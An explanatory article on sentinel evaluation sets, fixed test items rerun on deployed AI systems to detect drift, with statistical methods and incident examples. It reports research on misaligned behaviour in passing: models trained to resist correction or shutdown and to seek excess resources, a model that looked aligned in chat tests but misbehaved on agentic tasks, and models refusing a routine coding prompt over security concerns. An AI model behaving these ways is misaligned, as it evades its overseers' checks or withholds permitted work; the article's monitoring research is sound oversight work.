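# Sentinel evaluation sets: tracking a deployed AI model's condition by rerunning the same tests

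## What a sentinel set is and what it stands in for

A sentinel evaluation set, or sentinel set, is a fixed collection of test items that someone reruns at intervals on a deployed AI system to detect changes in it. Suppose a company has built a customer-service assistant on a language model it rents from a provider. Every night a script puts the same 200 questions to the assistant and counts the correct answers. For weeks the count has stayed close to 170, but one morning it is 158. The model still has the same name, and as far as anyone at the company knows, the assistant hasn't changed since the day before.

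Many things could explain the lower count. The provider may have put a new model behind the old name or changed the software that runs it. A colleague may have edited the assistant's instructions without telling anyone. If a second model marks the answers, that model may have changed. The drop could also be chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently from one night to the next. The team wants to know whether customers get worse help today than they did last week, and it uses the 200 questions, whose answers it already knows, as a stand-in for that.

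### The layers of a deployed system

The deployed system is the model as users encounter it. It includes the weights (the numbers that training produced), the software and hardware that run them, the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before every conversation), settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers, the tools it can call, and any memory it keeps of earlier exchanges. Any of these can change while the system's name stays the same.

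The weights behind a model name may change while the name stays the same. A provider serves each model at an endpoint, an address that outside programs call with a model name, and some names mean "the newest version". OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on June 24, 2026, the company updated `chat-latest`, which points to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Models overview* described aliases that typically move to a new version within a week of its release, and advised customers to name a specific version in production. The timing is hard to predict from outside. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, one participant noted that `gpt-4o` still did not point to the newest dated version, which was by then six months old.

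The usual remedy is a pinned version, a model name that the provider says will always refer to the same weights. Anthropic states in its platform documentation that, from its 4.6 generation onward, even model names without a date are pinned. It says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name and releases newer versions under new names. Customers have to trust this because they cannot inspect the weights.

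Faults in the infrastructure that runs a model's weights can also change its answers, even when the version is pinned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and early September of that year. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, a misconfiguration on one type of chip, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), could drop the most likely next word from consideration.

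In the spring of 2026, Anthropic changed the settings, memory and system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, while users saw the same model names. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 and reversed this on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and it removed the line four days later because it hurt coding quality.

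These three changes affected the product built on top of the API, the interface through which outside programs reach the model, but not the API itself. A sentinel set that sent its questions straight to the API would therefore not have detected them. Even a set that went through the product would have missed the memory bug if it asked one question per session and never left a session idle for an hour. Similarly, a search tool returns whatever its index holds that day, and a test that switches the tool off cannot detect a change in it. So the first decision about a sentinel set is where its questions enter the system.

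### Condition, reading and drift

The condition of a deployed system is how well and in what manner it would behave across its real uses at a given time, which cannot be observed directly. A reading is the score from one run of the sentinel set. Drift is a change in the condition over time, whether gradual or in steps. In the opening example the reading fell by twelve, and the team still needs to find out whether this reflects drift.

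The components of a model's condition can change independently. An assistant may get worse at writing code while refusing dangerous requests as reliably as before, or refuse less reliably while coding just as well. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave two small open-weight models further training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then questioned them about matters unrelated to medicine. A preliminary run measured seven dimensions of behaviour. The clearest shifts were in whether the model seeks resources beyond what its task needs and whether it accepts correction or shutdown by its operator, but the overall score across all seven did not change. Kaplan induced these shifts deliberately, so they are little evidence of how often a provider's update has a similar effect, but they do show that an average can stay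 flat while part of the condition changes.

The model's condition can also differ between users at the same moment. During the routing bug of August 2025, a minority of requests for Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, and a user whose conversation had landed on one was likely to stay there. Some customers got a worse system for hours while others noticed nothing. If the bug had affected the team in the example at its initial rate of 0.8%, a nightly run of 200 questions would have hit the wrong servers once or twice, too rarely to show in the count.

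### Why nobody can observe the condition directly

It is hard to check how well a deployed system is doing on the requests users actually send, because those requests rarely come with a correct answer. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract usually does so because they have not read it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, lists this among the field's standing problems, and 15 of the sources report it. The true outcome may arrive late or never, or the operator's own response may prevent anyone from observing it. For example, if a bank blocks every payment that a model flags as fraud, it may never learn which of them were legitimate.

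User complaints are a poor sample of a model's faults. They come only from users who noticed a problem, thought it worth reporting and knew where to report it, so a wrong answer that looks right produces none. Their volume also varies for reasons unrelated to the model's condition. In both its 2025 and 2026 incidents, Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. In 2025 the first complaints came in early August, but the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules then limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. In 2026 each of the three changes affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Complaints eventually led to the discovery of all these faults,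 but they could not provide a steady measure of how bad the problems were.

Asking the model about itself does not help either because, as Kaplan points out, the same parameters that may have changed also produce the self-description. Researchers can read some traits from a model's internal activations, but that requires access to the weights, which a company renting the model lacks. The company can only send questions and examine the answers.

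### Other kinds of monitoring, and what a fixed set leaves out

Several other practices use the same materials as sentinel sets but keep different things fixed from one run to the next. What stays fixed determines what a changed result can mean.

| Method | What stays fixed between runs | What a changed result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| One-off benchmark | There is one run, usually before release | There is no second result to compare |
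| Sentinel set | The questions and, with care, the scoring | The system changed, the scoring changed, or chance |
| Scoring a sample of live traffic (the requests that real users send) | The scoring, with care | Any of these, or users now ask for different things |
| Monitoring inputs alone | The measure applied to the requests | Users now ask for different things, or chance |

A set of questions used as a benchmark should distinguish good models from bad ones. The same questions can also serve as a sentinel set, but then they should detect changes in a single system over time, and how that system compares with others hardly matters.

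Scoring live traffic has the advantage of using real requests, but both the requests and the judge, the person or model that scores the answers, can change over time. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, identifies both changes as long-term threats to such scores. Scores decay very gradually as incoming data or user behaviour changes. The framework's judge is a proprietary model, which its provider may replace without notice. Even a change in the prompt or the response format shifted one judge's AUC, a measure of how well it tells failures from acceptable results, by roughly 0.04. The framework therefore records the judge's identity with every run and compares each new score with baselines from two earlier periods. A sentinel set avoids the first threat because its questions stay the same when users change, but it is still fully exposed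 to changes in the judge whenever a model does the scoring.

Monitoring inputs takes the fewest resources of these methods and long predates language models. The operator checks whether incoming requests still resemble the ones used to test the system. For a rented model, this misses the most troublesome case, a change in the model itself. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) observes that systems built on large language models can drift in a way older language-processing systems could not, because the hosted model can change even when the system's code and input data do not.

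A sentinel set covers that case because its questions stay the same. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, and the judge is steady, the cause must be in the system. But users' needs can change a lot without affecting the score. The same methodology paper mentions Ebola and Zika as words that entered clinical language late. A set of clinical questions written before then would contain neither, so the system could get the same healthy score every night while doctors asked about little else. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in systems built on language models, accordingly advises testing every update on two sets, a persistent one and a fresh one that reflects the shift in what users ask. It also cautions that if the system now answers questions in the persistent set where it used to abstain, or escalates where it used to answer, the change should be inspected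 but may be an improvement.

### Where the idea comes from

Medical laboratories have worked this way for decades. A technician runs a control sample with known contents through the same analyser as the patients' blood. If the analyser misreads the control, the patients' results are suspect too, although nobody knows their true values. The word "sentinel" comes from disease surveillance. Health authorities that cannot count every case of influenza choose some clinics as sentinel sites, have them report in the same way every week, and infer the wider trend from those reports.

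A sentinel set has known answers, like a control sample, and relies on the same hope as a sentinel site, that a few well-chosen points will change along with the whole. The second idea is shakier. Patients at a sentinel clinic have the same influenza as everyone else, but 200 test questions may differ from customers' questions in ways that affect the model's behavior, including by looking like a test.

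Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, brought the idea to wide attention for language models. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, found large changes for better and worse, and called for continuous monitoring. They cite earlier work, including ChatLog, a project that had recorded ChatGPT's responses over time and found mostly small shifts, and studies of commercial services for simpler tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had an easier task than a team that runs a sentinel set nightly, because OpenAI offered both versions by date. They knew that an update had happened and needed only to measure its effects, while a team with a sentinel set usually has to establish first that anything happened.

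Kaplan complains that this study and later studies of deployed models never state the smallest change they could have detected. He compares them to an unchecked laboratory scale, and says one should know whether a scale gives the same reading for the same object twice, whether it reads a 100-gram weight as 100 grams, and how small a difference it can detect.

### How far current practice relies on indirect evidence

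The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues gives the broadest picture available of what operators do after release. Of its 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are "gray" literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools, plus preprints. Naveed and colleagues find that monitoring depends heavily on proxies, such as statistical distances between old and new data, crossed thresholds, scores from model judges, response times, and error rates. Many sources track whether inputs or outputs have shifted, but only two track whether the relation between an input and its correct outcome has shifted, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. The review concludes that monitoring in practice is better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

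There is little evidence that the proxies work. Among the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Of the 45 with no formal evaluation, 42 are gray literature, and product pages seldom report trials, so the figure reflects what vendors publish and can't be used to judge how well their tools perform. Gray literature also makes up 46 of the 50 sources that cover generative AI. The review divides a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the business application, and no source describes monitoring all five.

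The review sorts the evidence that monitors use into eleven kinds, including user feedback, logs of tool calls, and pairs of requests and responses. None of the eleven is specifically a sentinel set, meaning a fixed set of questions that the operator repeatedly puts to the live system. Such a set would also be a proxy, so the check that the review recommends for proxies applies to it directly. The operator samples cases that the monitor flagged and cases that it passed, waits for expert reviews, incident records or delayed outcomes, and counts how often the monitor was right.

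## Estimating a moving condition from repeated scores

When a team runs a sentinel set every night, each score is a noisy measurement of a condition that may have changed since the previous run. Relying only on the newest score means reacting to chance, while averaging many scores mixes in weeks when the system may have been better or worse than it is now. The local-level model, a standard tool of time-series statistics, weights each score by its precision and by how far the system could have moved since. Zhang and Esposito (2026) apply this model to a deployed AI agent in *Reliability of AI Agents*, and most of their version also applies to sentinel sets.

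### The state model

One part of the model describes how the condition moves from week to week:

condition next week = condition this week + deliberate change + unexplained movement

Deliberate changes are those the operator makes on known dates, such as releasing a new version or rewriting the system prompt. Unexplained movement comes from anything the operator has no record of, such as a provider updating a model without changing its name or someone editing a configuration without logging it. This movement averages zero, so the statistical model has no built-in decline over time. Its variance per week is the drift rate, q.

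Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical distance. With q = 1 on a 100-point scale, the condition typically changes by one point in a week. The variances of independent changes add, so the variance after h weeks is qh. The typical change is therefore two points after four weeks and four points after sixteen.

The other part of the model describes the score:

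reading = condition + severity of the judge + noise

Noise is whatever would differ if the team ran the test again at the same moment on the same system. If each item contributes noise with variance s², averaging n items reduces the variance to s²/n. Severity is a shift that a particular judge adds to every score, downward if the judge is strict and upward if lenient. Scoring more items with the same judge does not reduce it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about leaderboards, where collecting more comparisons from a biased judge only narrows the error bars around a biased estimate.

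### Updating the estimate

At any time the team has an estimate of the condition and a variance P that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. While no new reading comes in, the estimate stays where it is and the variance grows, from P to P + qh after h weeks. A new run of n items then reduces the variance to

1 / (1/(P + qh) + n/s²)

Precision is the reciprocal of variance, so the formula adds the precision of the old estimate to that of the new reading. The estimate moves towards the reading by a fraction (P + qh) / (P + qh + s²/n) of the gap between them.

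Suppose the old estimate is 80 with variance 4, q is 1 per week, and four weeks have passed, so the variance has grown to 8. The team runs the set and gets 74, with a sampling variance (s²/n) of 9. The estimate should move down by 8/17 of the six-point gap, or about 2.8 points, to 77.2. Its variance falls to 72/17, or about 4.2.

The estimate depends heavily on q. If the team believed that the system never moved on its own, it would set q to zero and arrive at 78.2. After many more runs with q at zero, the estimate would hardly respond to new scores. A team that believed in very fast drift would discard earlier scores and report 74. With a run every four weeks and the same noise, the variance settles at about 4.3, and more runs on this schedule won't reduce it further because drift between runs adds back as much uncertainty as each run removes.

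Deliberate changes need separate treatment because a release can move the condition much further than it drifts in a month without one. A team that knows roughly what a release should do can add the expected effect to its estimate and increase the variance. If the team can't predict the effect, it can let the condition change by any amount on the release date, so that the new estimate depends almost entirely on the next reading. Zhang and Esposito do this in one version of their analysis.

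### Finding the drift rate

A team has to estimate the drift rate from the readings themselves. If two readings from the same judge are h weeks apart, the variance of their difference is qh + 2s²/n. Only the drift term, qh, grows with the gap, so the team can separate drift from noise by comparing short gaps with long ones. In the example above, the variance would be about 18.1 for readings one day apart, nearly all of it from noise, and 30 for readings twelve weeks apart.

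*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tracker that runs about 100 fixed tests on commercial models once a day. In the second half of August 2026, accuracy changed enough from day to day to alter the ranking, and the top three models often swapped places. The paper treats this as meaningful variation in performance. But on 100 tests, the score of a model that gets 80% right can have a standard deviation of up to four points from chance alone. Running the tests several times on the same day would show how much of the variation was due to chance.

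Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, reports how much scores varied within a day and across weeks. He gave the same 240 prompts to three language-model services every week for ten weeks, and three trained raters scored the answers. The variance within a day was similar for all three services, between 0.04 and 0.06. The variance across weeks was 0.11 for a service that stayed stable, 0.35 for one that improved, and 0.98 for one whose scores dropped sharply midway through the study. Wiese could tell when the drop happened but not why, because the provider published no record of its changes.

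### How often to run the set

Running a set more often costs more and leaves less uncertainty. Let c be the cost of one run and k the cost, per week, of each unit of variance in the estimate. Just after a run the variance is P₀, and it climbs steadily to P₀ + qh just before the next, so on average it is P₀ + qh/2. The total cost per week is therefore

c/h + k(P₀ + qh/2)

If P₀ does not depend on h, the total is lowest where the saving from a slightly longer interval equals the added cost of uncertainty, that is, where c/h² = kq/2. Solving for h gives the rule

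h* = √(2c/(kq))

With c = $200, k = $25 and q = 1, the best interval between runs is √(400/25), or four weeks. At that interval the team spends $50 a week on runs and loses $50 a week to drift between runs. If the system drifted four times as fast, the best interval would be two weeks.

The rule holds when the sampling variance is small compared with qh, the drift that builds up between runs. It doesn't hold in the worked example, where the sampling variance is 9 and four weeks of drift add only 4. In that case P₀ rises with the interval, and a team has to use the full expression that Zhang and Esposito derive, P₀ = (√((qh)² + 4qhs²/n) − qh)/2. With the same costs, the best interval is about 2.8 weeks. Using the rule anyway would make little difference here, since running every four weeks costs only about 3% more than the optimum.

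k is harder to determine. Using it assumes that losses grow with the square of the error, and its value depends on whether anyone can act on the result. Zhang and Esposito prove that if repairs cannot respond to what an evaluation finds, the evaluation has no value, regardless of its size or frequency. They did not know k or the cost of a batch for the company they studied, so they did not compute an optimal interval.

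They instead computed a horizon, which needs neither number. If D is the smallest change the operator cares about, the typical error of the estimate reaches D after (D² − P)/q weeks without a new reading. With the variance above (P = 4.2), q = 1, and D = 3 points, the horizon is just under five weeks.

### An interviewing agent scored for five months

Zhang and Esposito fitted the model to Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 job interviews a week for the recruitment company micro1. Their working paper, dated October 2026, is preliminary. *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), a micro1 event announcement, lists Esposito as the company's chief economist, so one of the two authors works for the firm whose product the study finds to have improved.

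Human reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews held between March 26 and August 24, 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored nine families of behavior, including latency, interruption handling and conversation structure. The study's index is the average of these scores, and one unit equals one standard deviation across individual recordings. The reviewers separately flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or audio and video too far out of sync for the interview to recover.

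Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until May 21, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. On recordings from the same batches, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

The raw monthly trend was flat, at 0.002 standard deviations. After Zhang and Esposito removed the reviewer effects and smoothed the results, the index rose by 0.53 between late March and August 10. From May 9 onward, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but B's arrival lowered the raw average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13.

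The correction is possible because A and B scored recordings from the same batches. If B had replaced A in May without any overlap, nobody could have distinguished a stricter reviewer from a worse agent. A's scores alone, which need no correction, also rise by 0.124 a month, compared with 0.102 in the adjusted data. This check would miss a shift in standards that both reviewers shared.

A single correction for severity would still have been wrong for some measures and batches. B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations below A's on latency, where a reviewer has to decide how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 below on conversation structure. B was more lenient than A on critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often within the same batches. The gap on the index also varied more than chance would explain, from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches that both scored.

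### How long the readings stayed useful

The company's change log recorded three production releases during the period that affected the agent's behavior. When Zhang and Esposito let the condition jump freely at those releases and estimated drift from the remaining gaps, the weekly standard deviation was 0.086, close to the 0.075 they got with the releases included. Most of the measured movement therefore happened between logged releases. The largest jump, 0.34, came between May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the most recent release.

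They could not determine the cause. Someone may have changed the configuration outside the main code repository, or the vendor may have updated the model without changing its name. The mix of applicants had also changed. Software jobs went from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and from June fewer applicants came through referrals.

A weekly standard deviation of 0.086 gives a q of about 0.0074. The largest change that the study associates with a release was 0.20, and without new readings the typical error of the estimate reaches that size after about five weeks. Across the 95% interval for the drift rate, this horizon ranges from one week to 21. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the condition wanders steadily, while the index moved in a few steps. When Zhang and Esposito also excluded the late-May step, the remaining data were consistent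 with no drift. The five-week figure therefore depends largely on one unexplained jump, and another system could have a very different horizon.

Support tickets moved in the same direction as the adjusted index. From May 5 to September 17, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which the same users filed through the same system. They fell by about 7% a month relative to the number of interviews. The absolute number of interview tickets did not fall, because the number of interviews roughly doubled.

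This modestly supports the adjusted index. Both series moved fairly steadily over the summer, so any other steady trend would have matched them just as well. Applicants may also have become more or less inclined to complain. The ticket record starts in May, too late to check the spring, when critical failures were rising. Because the company evaluated the agent throughout, the study cannot show whether evaluation caused any of the improvement.

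### When the judge is a model

Model judges differ in severity too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social-media comments on a ten-question survey about hate speech, and fitted a model with a severity term for each rater. The language models differed systematically from human raters, by amounts that varied with the question. For instance, they had a much higher threshold for agreeing that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence.

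*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of consecutive open-weight models as judges of research proposals and found no common direction of change in strictness, so an operator who replaces a judge with a newer version cannot assume it will be stricter. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on proposals chosen as test cases, but on a broader pool the difference was small enough to be chance.

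The third pair shows how the additive model can fail. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific and sensible justification for each. No correction for severity can recover distinctions that the judge no longer makes. Even the Qwen judges, whose scores differed mostly by a constant shift, disagreed about 37% of the proposals that belonged in the top 30%. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating only if the order of the scores stays the same. If the order changes, the operator has to rescore the old material, and if the scores collapse onto one value, the operator should not use the new judge.

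An operator can measure a judge's severity separately from the system's condition by keeping old answers as well as old questions. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), people score a set of answers once, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. The answers never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. Questions with an exact correct answer avoid the problem because a simple program can check the responses.

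### What changes when the items are fixed

Every batch in Zhang and Esposito's study contained recordings of new interviews with new applicants, so the study did not use a sentinel set. The same equations apply to a fixed set, but their terms mean something different.

Scores vary less between runs when the questions stay the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation in a model's answers to the same question from the variation due to which questions were drawn. Only the first kind affects a comparison between two runs on the same questions. If an assistant always gets 160 of 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, its average score is 170, and its nightly scores have a standard deviation of 2.2. If the team drew 200 new questions every night from a large pool with the same mix, the standard deviation would be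 5.0.

Comparisons between different models also benefit, though usually less. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which two models' scores across questions have a correlation of 0.5, and analyzing question-by-question differences reduces the variance of the comparison by a third.

A drift rate estimated from a fixed test set also measures only changes in the system. In the interviewing study, a batch with more difficult applicants could make the agent look worse. A fixed set prevents this, but a horizon calculated from its drift rate will be too long if users' requests are changing.

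The last difference concerns how the set relates to real use. Test questions may be easier or harder than users' requests, so the reading of a fixed set contains a constant gap:

reading = condition + gap between set and real use + severity + noise

Running the set ten times a night reduces the noise but not the gap between the model's performance on the set and on real questions. That gap cancels out when the team compares two readings, provided that it stays the same. If a model update improves answers to test-like questions more than answers to real ones, the gap changes and the team measures a larger improvement than users get. The team cannot detect this from the rule for updating its estimate, and the estimate's small variance then describes only how well the team knows the set's score.

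### Opposite movements within one score

The model so far treats the condition as a single number, although its components can move independently. A total score is a weighted sum of them, and when the system changes, the score changes by

(weight of A × change in A) + (weight of B × change in B) + …

A component's weight depends on how many items test it and how sensitive those items are to changes in it. An item that the system always passes doesn't change the score until the system starts to fail it. In the interviewing study, most of the nine families earned full marks in more than 90% of recordings, so changes in the index came from only a few of them.

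Suppose half of a sentinel set tests coding and half tests whether the assistant refuses dangerous requests, and a model update raises the first score by six points and lowers the second by six. The total stays at 80. Under the update rule, a new reading of 80 narrows the variance and leaves the team more confident that nothing has happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, from a few large reversals, or from two systems solving different tasks. With fixed items, a team can look up which answers changed, which it can't do with fresh recordings.

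The April 12 release of the interviewing agent raised its quality index but also made critical failures more common. The release included a new speech model, a rewritten voice component and a much-changed prompt. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after the release with the two before it and found that the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, conversation structure by 0.37 standard deviations, and the critical failure rate by 4.7 percentage points. Over the full period, the smoothed critical failure rate rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% around May 9, then fell to 2.5% in August.

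The index did not count critical failures separately, so anyone who followed it alone would have recorded an improvement in April. Including the failures in the index might not have helped, because a combined score that subtracted about 0.043 for every percentage point of critical failures would have shown no change.

With only four batches, the comparison cannot establish that the release caused either change. A recording fault may also have contributed to the failures. When an applicant reconnected during an interview, a second recording could overwrite the first, and a reviewer might have blamed the agent. Zhang and Esposito cannot tell how many failures arose this way. Either way, the engineers needed to respond differently to the two measures.

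Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend reporting the families separately. In the state model, each component then has its own condition, drift rate and severity. The separate scores are noisier than the total. If a team splits 200 questions into five groups of 40, the sampling variance of each group's score is about five times that of the total, so the team needs a larger change, or more runs, to show convincingly that any one component has changed.

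Separate scores still cover only what the form has questions about. In the spring of 2026 the company was also testing changes on an unreleased version of the agent, and almost all of that version's scores came from one reviewer. The reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in the weeks before a decline to 3.9 at its lowest point, while the index barely moved and nearly all of the nine families stayed close to full marks. Something had gone badly wrong that none of the technical questions covered, and Zhang and Esposito take this as a reason to keep one question about overall impression on the form.

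## Choosing the items and deciding how many are needed

A sentinel set can detect a change only if the change makes the system answer some items differently. This depends on how hard the items are for the system and which parts of the system they use. The number of items determines how small a change the team can distinguish from chance.

### Difficulty and ceilings

An item that the system always passes or always fails can reveal change in only one direction, and a small change in the system usually won't alter the result. An item that the system passes about half the time responds to small changes in either direction, but its result also varies more by chance.

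Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, expresses this trade-off. Its two-parameter form gives the chance that a system of ability θ passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the system passes half the time, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability of passing, P, rises around that point. P changes with ability at a rate of a × P(1 − P), and the variance of a single result is P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), which measures how much information one result provides about a small change in ability. It is highest when P is one half.

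The table shows what happens to items with a = 1 when the system's ability falls by half a unit.

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Standard deviation of one result | Items needed to match one item at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 80% | 71% | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 92% | 0.22 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.10 | 25 |

The item at 50% is the noisiest, but it is still the most informative because its pass rate moves so much further. Items with steeper curves respond more to the same decline. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a discrimination of 2.45 as an example of a steep curve, and at that value the decline takes an item from 50% to 23%. But according to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), higher discrimination adds little information when an item's difficulty is far from the system's ability.

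Easy items are still useful because their results vary so little from run to run. If a system passes each of 100 easy items 99.9% of the time, three or more failures in one night would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 nights. A few dozen easy items can therefore catch a serious breakdown, while items of medium difficulty detect smaller changes. As systems improve, the medium items become easy and the team has to replace them.

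Published values of a (discrimination) and b (difficulty) are a poor guide to which items to pick. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they describe how items relate to the models in a particular analysis, and the difficulty estimate becomes unstable when discrimination is close to zero. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it found the highest average discrimination in subjects such as high-school government and psychology, and the lowest in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. A team that kept only the most discriminating items would drop most of the mathematics, even if its users mostly ask for mathematics. Items that separate strong models from weak ones also may not respond to a fault in one model's serving software. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* adds that when a model's answers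 vary a lot from run to run, a few results cannot show which questions are at fault.

A more direct method is to measure each candidate item's pass rate by running it about 20 times on the deployed system. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish a 50% pass rate from 95%, but not 95% from 99%. The team should then discard these trial results and measure the baseline with new runs. If it kept items that the system happened to pass in the trial and used the same results as the baseline, the score would fall on the next run even if the system had not changed.

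### Covering the layers that can change

The set needs items that depend on each layer of the deployed system, because even items of the right difficulty will miss a fault in a part they never use. The memory bug in Claude Code, for example, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

| Layer | Items that exercise it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Questions from each subject users ask about, requests the system should refuse, and harmless requests that resemble them |
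| Serving software and hardware | Long inputs and long answers, sent at different hours and by every route that customers use |
| System prompt | Tasks sent through the product itself, including some that need a long answer |
| Settings | The same items at each reasoning level that users can choose |
| Tools | Tasks that the system can complete only by calling a tool and using the result |
| Memory and session handling | Conversations of many turns, and sessions that a script resumes after an hour or a day |

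Several findings that Kaplan cites show why single chat questions are not enough. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the ratio between harmful and helpful behavior had flipped by the second test. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Dickson (2025) trained models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers twice as often when he asked them to respond in a structured data format.

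Settings matter for the same reason. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of which was harmful, and the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers as the share of harmful advice rose. An operator who shortens the reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that the sentinel set missed at the old setting.

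A sentinel set should include items that test output format, since another program often has to read the answer. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for database queries and authentication stayed stable across the models, while answers to tasks with structured output varied more. One model wrapped its answers in extra metadata, and another wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. On a prompt that an older model had completed, three models returned empty JSON, a common data format, because of security concerns. A check for valid JSON alone might have missed these refusals.

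Most of these comparisons were between different models, so they are better evidence of where behavior can vary than of how often a deployed system drifts. In one case, Chishti and colleagues did see a change under a single model name. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but with so few runs the difference could have been chance.

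They also acknowledge that they wrote their prompts by anticipating failures and had no guarantee of coverage. Conventional software testing has systematic ways to improve coverage, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, but nobody has a comparable method for requests in ordinary language. Past incidents and the operator's support tickets are a reasonable place to start, but they only cover failures that someone noticed.

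### Separate groups with separate scores

Items that test different things should go into separate groups, each with its own score. A single average can hide opposite changes in different groups, and it can also hide estimation errors. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), which studies how to shrink benchmarks, notes that a small subset can overestimate some capabilities and underestimate others. When these errors cancel, the overall error is close to zero even though every capability is badly estimated.

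Separate groups also let a team set a different standard for each, which a single pass rate would not allow. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on complex database code, produce the correct format every time and never write insecure code.

Each group then needs enough items to support its own conclusion. If 40 items test security and the assistant passes them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. It makes sense to give most items to the groups where a small decline would do the most harm or where items are quick to test. A program can check 500 JSON answers in seconds, whereas a test that leaves a session idle for an hour takes at least that long.

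### Noise in an unchanged system

Two runs on an unchanged system rarely give identical results. One reason is that language models normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was worded differently. Even at zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

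Those figures count any difference in wording, and most such differences wouldn't turn a pass into a fail. Kaplan quotes a more relevant measurement from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT versions, in which the same version's answers conflicted on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

Variation at zero temperature comes largely from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this batching as a main reason the same request to an endpoint can get different answers. Other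 customers' traffic can therefore affect the result, so a team measuring its set's normal variation should run the set at both busy and quiet hours.

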